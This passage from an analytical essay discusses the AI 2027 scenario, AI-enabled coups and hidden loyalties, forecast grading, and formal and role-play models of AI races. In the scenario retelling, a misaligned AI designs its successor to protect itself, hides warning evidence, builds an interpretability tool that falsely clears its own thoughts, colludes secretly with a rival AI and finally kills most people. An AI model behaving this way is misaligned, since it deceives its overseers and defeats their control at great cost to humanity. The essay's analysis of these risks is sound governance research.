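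Most of those affected have no part in the decision. Congress can summon witnesses but has no seat on the committee. Allied governments and the other American developers have no seat either. No scientist from outside OpenBrain has examined Agent-4.

### Two votes, two endings

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not their cause. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 can predict what evidence would make the committee stop, and makes sure none appears. It builds a tool for reading AI models' thoughts that gives accurate results in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless.

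China, now three months behind, asks for a treaty to pause development, and the president refuses because America is winning. In 2028 the American and Chinese AIs reach a secret agreement. The following year both governments celebrate a peace deal under which they replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The successor actually serves the two older AIs. In 2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The race between two states ends in a unipolar outcome that neither wanted, through the kind of alliance between AIs that Ruthenis warned about.

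In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down instead. OpenBrain closes the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 communicate, and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, giving it five times the expertise it had before. They isolate frozen versions of Agent-4 from earlier weeks and ask each one the same questions. Because the copies can't coordinate their answers, they contradict one another, which persuades OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is also misaligned, but it reasons in plain English that people can read. Its multiplier is only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

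OpenBrain has lost its lead by December, as opponents of a slowdown had predicted. The president then uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry, to close the advanced AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent, and it recovers its lead. In 2030, pro-democracy protests in China turn into a bloodless coup that the AIs had planned for years, and countries join a world government under obvious American control.

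So the hopeful ending is nearly as unipolar as the other one. Secrecy contributes to this, because by the time OpenBrain's American rivals understand how far ahead it is, they can bargain for little more than a place in the merged project. The surviving project answers to a committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president.

### Whom an aligned AI would obey

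If that committee's AI does what people tell it to do, the outcome depends heavily on who gives the instructions. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use such a system to take over a country. Davidson also expected power to concentrate in a few hands when he criticised *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The soldiers, officials and engineers whom a plotter needs can refuse to take part, but AI could replace them, as it could the police in *Gradual Disempowerment*. OpenBrain's employees save their chief executive by protesting, but their protest would have harmed the company much less if Agent-4 could already run everything without them. Soldiers' refusal would likewise matter much less to a plotter with an army of drones whose software did not keep them from firing on a crowd.

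A second danger is a hidden loyalty, in which a model appears to serve its company or government but really serves one person or group. OpenBrain's Spec sets out the rules its models should follow. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that if the Spec told a model to obey the chief executive, the chief executive could order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her. This would probably be legal. Each generation could then pass the loyalty on to the next, and by the time the military used these models, the chief executive might be the only person who knew.

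Exclusive access to advanced AI is dangerous even if the AI has no hidden loyalty. A few insiders with a superhuman AI political strategist could outmanoeuvre everyone who relied on weaker advice, especially if those rivals were using an AI that gave them subtly bad advice.

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to write rules against helping with coups into their models' instructions and their government contracts, and to test models for hidden loyalties. They also want developers to tell outsiders what their models can do and how the company uses them, and to give several independent groups access to the same capabilities. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that developers could train military AI to obey the law and to stay out of genuine constitutional disputes. AI systems that design their own successors could refuse to secretly change those successors' goals.

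OpenBrain's committee adopts some of these measures in the slowdown ending. The full committee has to approve any change to the Spec, and each member can read the others' conversations with the AI. Before the 2028 election, both main parties get equal access, partly because members fear that someone would otherwise go to the press. But these rules mostly protect committee members from one another. OpenBrain releases a superhuman model that it has secretly instructed to improve public feeling about AI. A duty to publish all instructions to its models would have exposed this.

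A commenter on LessWrong argued that humans plotting to seize power would also make it easier for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because they would have to trust it with a great deal and couldn't easily ask other people to watch it. If the commenter is right, human power grabs and AI takeovers need some of the same safeguards. In the slowdown ending, readable reasoning makes it harder for a model to scheme and for an executive to hide a loyalty built into it.

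### How the forecast compares with 2025

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first part of the scenario with what actually happened. They concluded that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. A simple average of their 15 predictions gives 75 percent, but they trust that figure less because seven of the 15 concern computing power.

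| Measure | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85 percent | 74.5 percent |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over other top American companies | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The scenario was published 21 months before January 2027. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, and the move from full coding automation to superintelligence runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which shifts this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for full coding automation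 was 2029, and Lifland's was the early 2030s.

The team had overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research. In a randomised trial published after the scenario, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools. The grade on this measure was therefore poor more because the starting estimate was too high than because progress had since been slow. One of the graders made the same point in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, and added that revenue had since moved further ahead of the forecast and valuations were about on track.

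The last row of the table matters most for the committee's decision. OpenBrain's leaders worry about one rival, which is Chinese and two months behind. If several American companies were also within two months, a pause at the leading company would hand the lead to another American company first. Officials who fear China might mind that less than a Chinese lead. But a committee attached to one company couldn't slow the others, so it would have to persuade them or rely on a rule that applied to all. Forced mergers would be harder too, because companies that are nearly level would have less reason to give in.

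Secrecy may also have been weaker than in the story. A reader of the grading post guessed that the public was getting the best coding models only about a month after the companies had them. The scenario had led the reader to expect a delay of at least four months. Only the companies could confirm the guess.

Open-weight models hardly appear in the scenario after early 2026, when one matches an older OpenBrain model, but Chinese developers have continued to release strong ones. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard on the Effective Altruism Forum that shares its title with the earlier essay it grades, lists the prediction that open-source models would fade as that essay's clearest mistake. If anyone can download a model seven or eight months behind the frontier, a stolen one is worth less, and a company can't keep a capability to itself for long. At a research multiplier of 50, however,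 seven months would be equivalent to almost 30 years of ordinary research.

### Too fast, or too hopeful

Many readers took the title as a firm prediction and later concluded the team was wrong. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* covers the team's revised dates and quotes Kokotajlo's reply that 2027 was always a central estimate. The scenario itself says that events in 2027 could happen up to five times faster or slower.

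The team has also admitted a mistake in a graph it shared with the forecast, which showed the length of coding task that AI could complete 80 percent of the time. Real progress is at 66 percent of the pace predicted by the mistaken curve, but 104 percent of the pace predicted by a typical curve from the model the team was actually using.

A later date wouldn't by itself give the committee better information. The scenario's institutions fail because the multiplier climbs within months while knowledge of it stays inside the company, and that could happen in 2030 as easily as in 2027. A slower climb would help more, because Congress and allied governments would have more time to find out and respond. Lifland's median for the period from automated coding to superintelligence is two years, about twice as long as in the story.

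Other critics think the scenario is too optimistic. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* praises the forecast but considers the race ending the only realistic path, and says the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". This criticism has merit, because in the slowdown ending OpenBrain goes from a misaligned model whose reasoning people can read to an aligned one in about two months, with hundreds of researchers working under pressure from an equally advanced rival.

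Kokotajlo and colleagues largely concede this. They say the ending makes optimistic technical assumptions, and they wrote it as the most likely way for people to stay in control from that starting point, not as a plan they recommend. Axios' *First look* (2026) covers a July 2026 proposal presented by a researcher named Larsen, apparently *AI 2027* co-author Thomas Larsen. The proposal calls for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, with companies in several countries developing superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

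### What would have changed the vote

The committee hears the same evidence in both endings, but in one of them two of its ten members change sides and it votes to slow down. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute that vote to public pressure and the members' own fears. The leak to the press matters mainly because it creates that pressure, and it comes in October, after Agent-4 has taken over much of the company's daily work.

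Disclosure would have been more useful in January 2027, when the safety team reported that Agent-2 might survive outside the company. OpenBrain could have told Congress and allied governments about that finding and the tripled pace of research. China's spies already knew, so a report without technical details would have revealed little to China. The argument over a slowdown could then have started nine months earlier, while researchers still understood most of what their AI was doing and before China had stolen a model.

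Another opportunity came in May. If OpenBrain's agreement with the British institute had covered internal deployment, outside evaluators would have had months to test Agent-3 instead of a week to test its smaller version. They might not have caught anything, since Agent-3 passes OpenBrain's honesty tests on well-defined technical work. But they would have known the company's models by September, when its alignment team needed a second opinion.

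By September, another warning memo would probably have made little difference. The members already had the case for stopping but lacked a decisive test result. OpenBrain gets that result only after the vote to slow down, by questioning isolated copies of Agent-4. It could have tried this before the vote, because it can question frozen copies while the working ones keep running. The result might have been less clear, since the researchers also relied on a lie detector they trained after closing the shared memory. Still, requiring outside researchers to run such a test before any vote on a suspect model would have used up days or weeks of a two-month lead.

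Chinese safety researchers convince their own leader that misalignment is a serious danger, and by November he is frightened enough to offer concessions. If the committee had known before its October vote that China would consider a pause, the two-month lead would have been a weaker argument for continuing. The offer comes too late to make a difference, because Agent-5 is already supplying the evidence that American leaders use to judge it.

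Even with better information, members whose company stood to lose its lead might still have voted to continue. The vote passes 6–4, so replacing two OpenBrain executives with members who had no stake in the company could have reversed it on the evidence the committee already had.

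## Three formal models of a race, and whether knowing a rival's progress makes it safer

OpenBrain's leaders kept a suspect AI running partly because they knew a rival was only two months behind. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to study that pressure apart from the rest of the story. Three models of an AI race lead to different advice about whether rivals should know one another's progress. All three are heavily simplified, so their numbers illustrate how a race can work but don't predict how a real one will go.

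### A single choice between speed and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c (its talent, money and other resources) and chooses its safety level s once, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

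A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 after a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who builds a working AI, while for a team with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the second team, because that is the chance that its hastier AI works. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, the chance that the leader's AI works times the value of a rival's success. The second team therefore overtakes whenever

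s − Δ > (1 − e)s,

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can be as careful as it likes up to that point, but it loses the race if it goes further. It chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e).

With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60 percent. If it chose 0.6 instead, the second team would overtake it by choosing just under 0.4, because the second team prefers a nearly 40 percent chance of winning safely to a 60 percent chance of a safe win by the leader, which it values half as much. If enmity were 0.2, the same leader could choose complete safety, with no risk of disaster. The teams' abilities would be the same, but the second team would have less to gain from winning.

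*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies this result to a pledge under which the winner gives a share of its winnings to good causes. If the teams value those causes as highly as their own profits, a pledge of 60 percent lowers the effective enmity from 0.5 to 0.2 and removes the risk in the example. If they value donations only 80 percent as highly, the pledge has to be about 65 percent. Both teams still gain from it, with the leader's expected payoff rising from 0.4 to 0.87 and the second team's from 0.2 to 0.70.

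Bova and colleagues also found that firms would rarely want to withdraw from such a pledge after learning one another's capabilities. Getting the winner to pay would be harder, because a company that had just won this race might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues compared three states of knowledge. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, every team knows every team's capability. Capabilities are random and spread evenly between 0 and a maximum µ. A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping every precaution, so when µ is large, talent and money usually decide the race.

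The case with no knowledge is the easiest to solve. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But the team also makes its AI more dangerous in the one case in n in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = µ/(en), or complete safety if that is more than 1. When a team knows only its own capability x, the corresponding formula is s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Averaging over all possible capabilities gives these risks of disaster:

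| Teams, enmity and µ | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 6 | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 6 | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, because a team that doesn't know its own strength can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or only add danger to a race it would win anyway. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this situation, because teams knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now compare their models on public benchmarks every few weeks, so the practical choice is between private and public knowledge.

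When knowledge is private, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When knowledge is public, the leader cuts corners whenever the second team is close behind, however strong both are. If µ is large, it is much more likely that two strong teams are close than that all teams are weak, so public knowledge is more dangerous. In the third row, public knowledge is safer. Precautions there slow a team so much that even strong teams take few of them when they can't see their rivals' progress. When they can see it, a leader that is comfortably ahead can be careful.

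The number of teams matters for the same reason. In the last two rows, going from two teams to five lowers the risk when knowledge is private but more than doubles it when knowledge is public. In most other cases adding teams raises the risk, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. That advice concerns only the race, and a merged project could still be dangerous after winning it.

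### Adding luck

In this model the higher score always wins. Two equally capable teams that know they are equal therefore take no precautions at all, even if they hardly mind losing to each other. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made the result less extreme by giving the weaker side a chance. With two states in the race, one that leads by some margin in score wins with probability

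1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)).

The parameter m measures decisiveness. With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 55 percent of the time when m = 1, 77 percent when m = 6 and 98 percent when m = 20. As m grows without limit, luck stops affecting the outcome and the result approaches that of Armstrong's model.

More decisive races, in which luck matters less, are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety then adds more to the chance of winning. Ignorance is still never worse than private knowledge, but whether public knowledge is worse than private knowledge now depends on how much luck matters. Two states that know they are close will sacrifice safety for a tiny lead only if a tiny lead decides the race. As luck plays a larger part, they quickly become more careful. A weak state that can't see its rival's progress changes its behaviour much less, and luck sometimes lets it win with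 a dangerous system.

In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity of 0.9 and µ = 1.44, public knowledge is safer until m reaches 6 and more dangerous above that. The harm above 6 may be small. Without any luck, the risk for these settings under Armstrong's formulas is about 49.5 percent whether knowledge is private or public.

The danger also grows if both the winner's and the loser's tests can cause a disaster. Each side then bears the full burden of its own precautions, but part of the benefit depends on how careful the other side is, so both take fewer.

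Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb was feasible. The United States spent heavily and later went ahead with the first test, even though the physicist Edward Teller had worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Secrecy added to the pressure. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

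Their evidence on public and private knowledge is more mixed. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about mass production of missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have prevented the rush, but when the United States learned that year how large its lead was, it evidently didn't slow down, and it had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

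The space race fits the theory better. Everyone could see that the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, sped up and launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe it as close to its rivals, but it was never near the superpowers, so its case is little evidence of what secrecy does in a close race.

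A state that knows it is far behind may give up the race altogether. Most countries without nuclear weapons accept limits on their programmes under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and get help with peaceful nuclear technology in return. Similarly, in the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), the state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up, provided that it is not very capable or the two states are only moderately hostile. *The IAEA Solution* (2022) builds on this with a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Several American companies are almost level near the AI frontier, so there is no obvious laggard there to offer such a bargain.

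### A race in which firms can change speed

The teams in Armstrong's model choose once, but real companies can slow down, watch their rivals and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that can do this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They wrote the paper in September 2026, soon after the head of Anthropic called for pacing, which means deliberately holding capability growth to a speed that safety work and institutions can match.

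Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g, less than 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. While it is above, a disaster can strike at any time, permanently ending both firms' profits. The hazard λ is the rate at which disasters arrive. It can increase with the distance above the threshold, but the calculations are simplest if it is constant.

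A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's increases. If both race at full speed, each firm's profits therefore grow at α − β. Firms discount future profits at a rate r.

Suppose the firms are level and exactly on the threshold. If both pace, they move at speed g and never face a disaster. Their future profits, measured in units of current profit, are worth

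1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If both race, profits grow faster, but the hazard works like an extra discount, and the value is

1 / (r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing together pays at least as much as racing together when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

With g = 0.5, α − β = 0.1 and r = 0.15, this cutoff is 0.05 and pacing is worth 10. Racing is worth 14.3 at λ = 0.02, so both firms prefer to race, but only 7.7 at λ = 0.08, where both would be better off pacing.

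This compares what the firms earn if they behave alike. That isn't enough to predict what each will do, because a firm might gain by racing while the other paces. We also need to know which pairs of strategies are equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing only its own strategy. Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing can be an equilibrium at and above the same cutoff, since each firm sees immediately when the other speeds up and can respond. But racing also remains an equilibrium until λ exceeds (1 − g)α.

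The two cutoffs differ because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. To give up one unit of capability, a firm has to stay on the threshold for 1/(1 − g) units of time, which avoids a total hazard of λ/(1 − g). If both firms do this, each loses α from its own slower progress and gains β from its rival's, for a net loss of α − β. A firm that slows down alone loses the full α.

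With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the three regions are:

- below λ = 0.05, only racing is an equilibrium
- from 0.05 to 0.15, both racing and pacing are equilibria
- above 0.15, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

A hazard of 0.08 falls in the middle region, where two firms with identical finances could end up in either equilibrium, depending on what each expects of the other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows down while a rival that always races catches up, and then resumes racing. The leader earns 0.3396, about 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start, so slowing down alone is a mistake. A public promise might matter most in this region, because it could change what the firms expect without changing their profits.

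### What the firms' profits leave out

The cutoffs reflect disasters only as lost profits. If time is measured in years, a hazard of 0.02 means an 18 percent chance of disaster within a decade, and the firms in the example would still prefer to race. People outside the firms might object strongly to that risk. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about losses to society.

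Cooperation between the firms isn't always safe for everyone else either. With α = 0.3, r = 0.15 and λ = 0.08, both firms could earn more by taking turns developing above the threshold than by pacing. A regulator who saw them cooperating would need to check what they had agreed to do.

Faster safety research helps because it reduces what the firms give up by pacing. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the lower cutoff would fall from 0.05 to 0.02. But racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as capability can, when the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold.

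The firms' willingness to stop also depends on how far above the threshold they already are. They would have to wait for safety to catch up, while still facing the hazard from the models they already had. With λ = 0.08 and the other numbers above, both firms prefer waiting to racing only if the wait is shorter than about 2.3 units of time. A delay in starting to pace may therefore take the firms past the point at which they are willing to stop.

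### Capabilities that rivals can't see

So far, each firm has always known the other's capability. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm keeps each new capability internal for a fixed time L before deploying it. Rivals see the capability, and it starts to earn money, only at deployment. A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can therefore race unseen for time L. By the time its rival responds, it has gained a lead of L(1 − g), which it keeps because both firms then race at full speed.

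The longest lag at which pacing can last depends on the hazard. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, it is about 3.1 units of time at λ = 0.08 and 1.0 at λ = 0.06. Just above the cutoff, at λ = 0.051, it is about 0.1, or five weeks if the unit is a year. Below the cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is. When the hazard is above 0.15, the lag doesn't matter, because firms pace to protect themselves whatever their rivals do.

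Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to show their internal progress. They suggest an embedded evaluator (an outside evaluator with standing access inside a developer) and name METR as an example. If the evaluator told rivals promptly what each firm had built, a firm would gain less by racing in secret.

The result depends on the assumption that hidden capabilities carry no risk until deployment, which is hard to defend after the 2026 breaches by unreleased models. The assumption matters even when nobody cheats, because two firms that deploy models exactly at the safety threshold have internal models gL above it. With g = 0.5 and a lag of 1, those internal models are always half a unit above the threshold, yet the calculation treats them as safe.

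If internal models were as dangerous as deployed ones, firms that appeared to be pacing would face the hazard continuously. At λ = 0.08, this kind of pacing would be worth 5.6 instead of 10, which is less than the 7.7 from racing. To be safe, the firms would have to keep their internal models at the threshold too and sell products some way below it. But cheating would also be less attractive, because a firm that raced in secret would face the danger immediately and earn the profits only later. An evaluator would be useful in either case, but here it would have to check that internal models were safe as well as watch for cheats.

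### When careless firms win and others copy them

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses an evolutionary model to describe which behaviour spreads. Teams compete in pairs within a large population, and over time they tend to copy whoever earns more rather than calculate an equilibrium.

A safe team needs W rounds of work to win a large prize B. An unsafe team works s times as fast, where s is greater than 1, so it needs only W/s rounds. With probability p, an unsafe team suffers a setback that wipes out everything it earned. Teams also earn a little in each round, but in what Han and colleagues call an early race, the prize is close and so large that those earnings hardly matter.

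Payoffs are averages per round. Two safe teams finish together and split the prize, so each earns B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe teams also split it, but they finish sooner and may lose it, so each earns (1 − p)sB/(2W). Safe play therefore pays everyone more when 1 > (1 − p)s, or

p > 1 − 1/s.

An unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, which is worth (1 − p)sB/W per round, and the safe team gets none of it. Suppose that s = 1.5, p = 0.5 and B/W = 100:

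| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| A safe team earns | 50 | 0 |
| An unsafe team earns | 75 | 37.5 |

Each team would earn 50 instead of 37.5 if everyone were safe. But an unsafe team earns more whether its rival is safe or unsafe, so the others copy it.

To find where this stops, Han and colleagues ask which behaviour earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. That comparison shows whether a safe newcomer takes over an unsafe population more easily than an unsafe newcomer takes over a safe one. A safe team's two payoffs add up to B/(2W), and an unsafe team's add up to (1 − p) × 3sB/(2W). Safe play is the likelier to spread when

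p > 1 − 1/(3s).

When the risk is between the two values, unsafe play spreads even though safe play would give everyone a higher payoff. At s = 1.5, this range is 33 to 78 percent. With five teams in each race instead of two, the lower end stays the same but the upper end rises to 94 percent, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team that beats the rest.

Han and colleagues recommend a safety rule only inside this band. Above 78 percent, teams already fear a setback enough to act safely, so a rule changes nothing. Below 33 percent, teams gain more from speed than they lose in prizes, so a rule that slowed them all down would lower their average earnings.

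One reason to distrust the lower end of the band is that only the teams' own earnings count. Han and colleagues tried a version in which a disaster hurts the other teams in the race, and the boundaries for an early race stayed the same, but neither version includes people outside the race. If a disaster could kill bystanders, a 30 percent risk would be a poor reason to leave firms alone.

The second is that the lower end exists only because payoffs are averaged per round. Two unsafe teams share the same prize as two safe ones but get it sooner. Someone who cared about the total prize but not its timing would prefer safe play at any risk above zero. Averaging per round makes sense if a team that finishes early can start on another prize, but it makes less sense if the race is for an AI that would change the whole economy.

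The advice can reverse in a late race, where the prize is so distant that earnings in each round matter more. Suppose a safe team loses half its normal share of the market, while an unsafe team has a 30 percent chance in each round of being caught by outsiders and earning nothing that round. With s still at 1.5, safe play spreads once the risk of a setback is above about 34 percent, but unsafe play would earn everyone more until the risk reaches 45 percent. Between those values, Han and colleagues would encourage teams to take more risk. A regulator would therefore have to know how close the prize was, how high the risk was, and how much speed teams gained by cutting corners, and developers disagree about all three.

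In the follow-up *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) dropped the assumption that any firm is equally likely to interact with any other. When a few firms have far more connections than the rest, unsafe play spreads less and regulation is less necessary. They suggest a regulator could influence the whole population through those few firms. This may describe the many companies that build on AI models better than the handful at the frontier, which all compete directly with one another.

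### Why the models disagree about transparency

Armstrong's model and Fudenberg and Koh's reach opposite conclusions about transparency, mainly because competitors use information differently in each. In Armstrong's model, each team chooses only once. Learning a rival's capability shows a team how close the race is, and if it is close, the team cuts corners and no one can respond afterwards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, play continues, so a firm that sees its rival's capability rising too fast can respond by racing. Because the rival knows this, it has less reason to break away.

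Knowing how strong a rival is also differs from knowing how it is behaving. The teams in Armstrong's model learn only about strength, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's learn about both, because they can work out a rival's speed from changes in its capability. An evaluator could try to report only behaviour, for example by confirming each month that a company had stayed within an agreed pace while keeping its scores private. Leading developers can already judge roughly how close they are to each other from the models they release, so such a report would probably add little of the pressure that Armstrong and colleagues worry about.

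Responding to a breach also requires reliable information. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model measure each other's capability perfectly, but real measurements are much rougher. If two companies agreed to advance at half the frontier's recent pace on Epoch AI's index and one cheated, it would be only about seven points ahead after a year, less than the width of the uncertainty range around a top score. Public benchmarks might not show whether it had cheated until well into the second year, even if it released every model immediately. Because the punishment is a full race, a false alarm could start the race the arrangement was meant to prevent.

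Detecting a breach doesn't help if the response is too weak. In Han and colleagues' early race, the chance that outsiders catch an unsafe team doesn't appear in either boundary. A team that is caught loses its earnings for that round, which are trivial compared with the prize, and the result is the same even if it loses its earnings in every later round. Unsafe teams would have a reason to slow down only if they could also lose the prize by getting caught, for instance because a regulator kept the winning model off the market.

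## People and language models playing the race

In the formal models, competitors choose the option with the highest payoff or copy whoever has the highest payoff. To see what people do in that position, researchers have had them play the race as a game. In 2026, they also had language models play one of these games.

### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise in which teams compete to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe patterns that recurred in 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

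A typical game had 8 to 12 players, including students, insurers, think-tank staff and employees of AI companies. In at least 39 games, some players worked or were training to work in AI development or governance. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is widespread.

The teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. Teams negotiate, then commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen. A team can take two policy actions that it invents, such as a treaty offer or a cyberattack, and it divides its research capacity among the available AI projects. A team can keep any of these choices secret. A facilitator decides the results, often by rolling dice.

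After deploying the most advanced AI, a team rolls to find out whether the system is safe. Several teams often deploy such systems on the last turn. Each rolls separately, and one unsafe system means a bad ending for everyone. If three systems each have an 80 percent chance of being safe, the chance that all three are safe is only 51 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assumed nearly the opposite, that a few friendly AIs could protect people from many hostile ones, so multipolar outcomes are more dangerous in the game than in their argument.

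Racing was the default, and companies almost always raced when they did their research in public. They told governments how important safety was but often neglected it themselves until late in the game. In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team that was about to deploy whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns, and no team chose to wait.

Stealing a model's trained parameters or research secrets was one of the most common moves. Because teams stole in secret, a company could learn near the end that its rival had everything the company had built. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In about a third of the most recent games, China used force to take Taiwan's chip factories.

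Governments and the public were usually dealing with the problems of the previous generation of AI. Some government teams were still working on misinformation while companies were trying to automate large parts of the workforce. AI became the deciding issue in an American presidential election in only a few games, and only at the end.

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes how one game ended in an earlier, looser version of the exercise. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't retell any single game. The three players in the 2019 example acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035, unemployment had reached 17.1 percent, but most people were content because they received a universal basic income and other social services. China was preparing to build a small city on Mars. As in *AI 2027*, the public learned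 about the most important system from a newspaper's sources. Several sources had told the *New York Times* that artificial general intelligence existed, and their confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 percent.

### What the good endings had in common

Games mostly ended well when governments cooperated, for example by coordinating safety research or agreeing on common rules. Pausing before anyone reached general AI often helped too, because it left time to check that the systems were safe. Agreeing that both sides' political systems would survive also often helped, because it gave the side that was behind less reason to attack. Almost every game had at least one team that championed safety, including games that ended badly, so having an advocate wasn't enough to ensure a good outcome.

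Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator could privately ask each party whether it would comply. Cheating was easier if the parties had put little effort into verification, and usually at least one party with substantial research capacity cheated. American companies in particular often hid their actions from their government, yet teams rarely prioritized auditing them.

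These patterns are weaker evidence than 43 games might suggest, because some of them come from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies outpace governments unless the governments act early, and they made AI progress faster than they expected at the time, so the governments' slowness is partly built into the game. The facilitators also designed the game, judged the players' actions and wrote the paper, and they had completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games.

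The players, who came mostly from Europe and North America, portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one. This may reflect their own expectations of China more than how its leaders would act.

The players' refusal to delay is harder to dismiss, because the rules allowed a delay, the facilitator offered one, and many players already worried about AI risk. But the game was about to end, and no player would have to face the consequences.

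Some evidence supports role-play as a general forecasting method. Avin and colleagues cite research in which people who acted out a conflict predicted the real decisions much better than people who only imagined themselves in the other side's place. Researchers could check those predictions against what happened, which nobody can yet do for a race to general AI.

### A race between two strangers

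Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a much simpler race under controlled conditions in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Each person played a company competing against one other.

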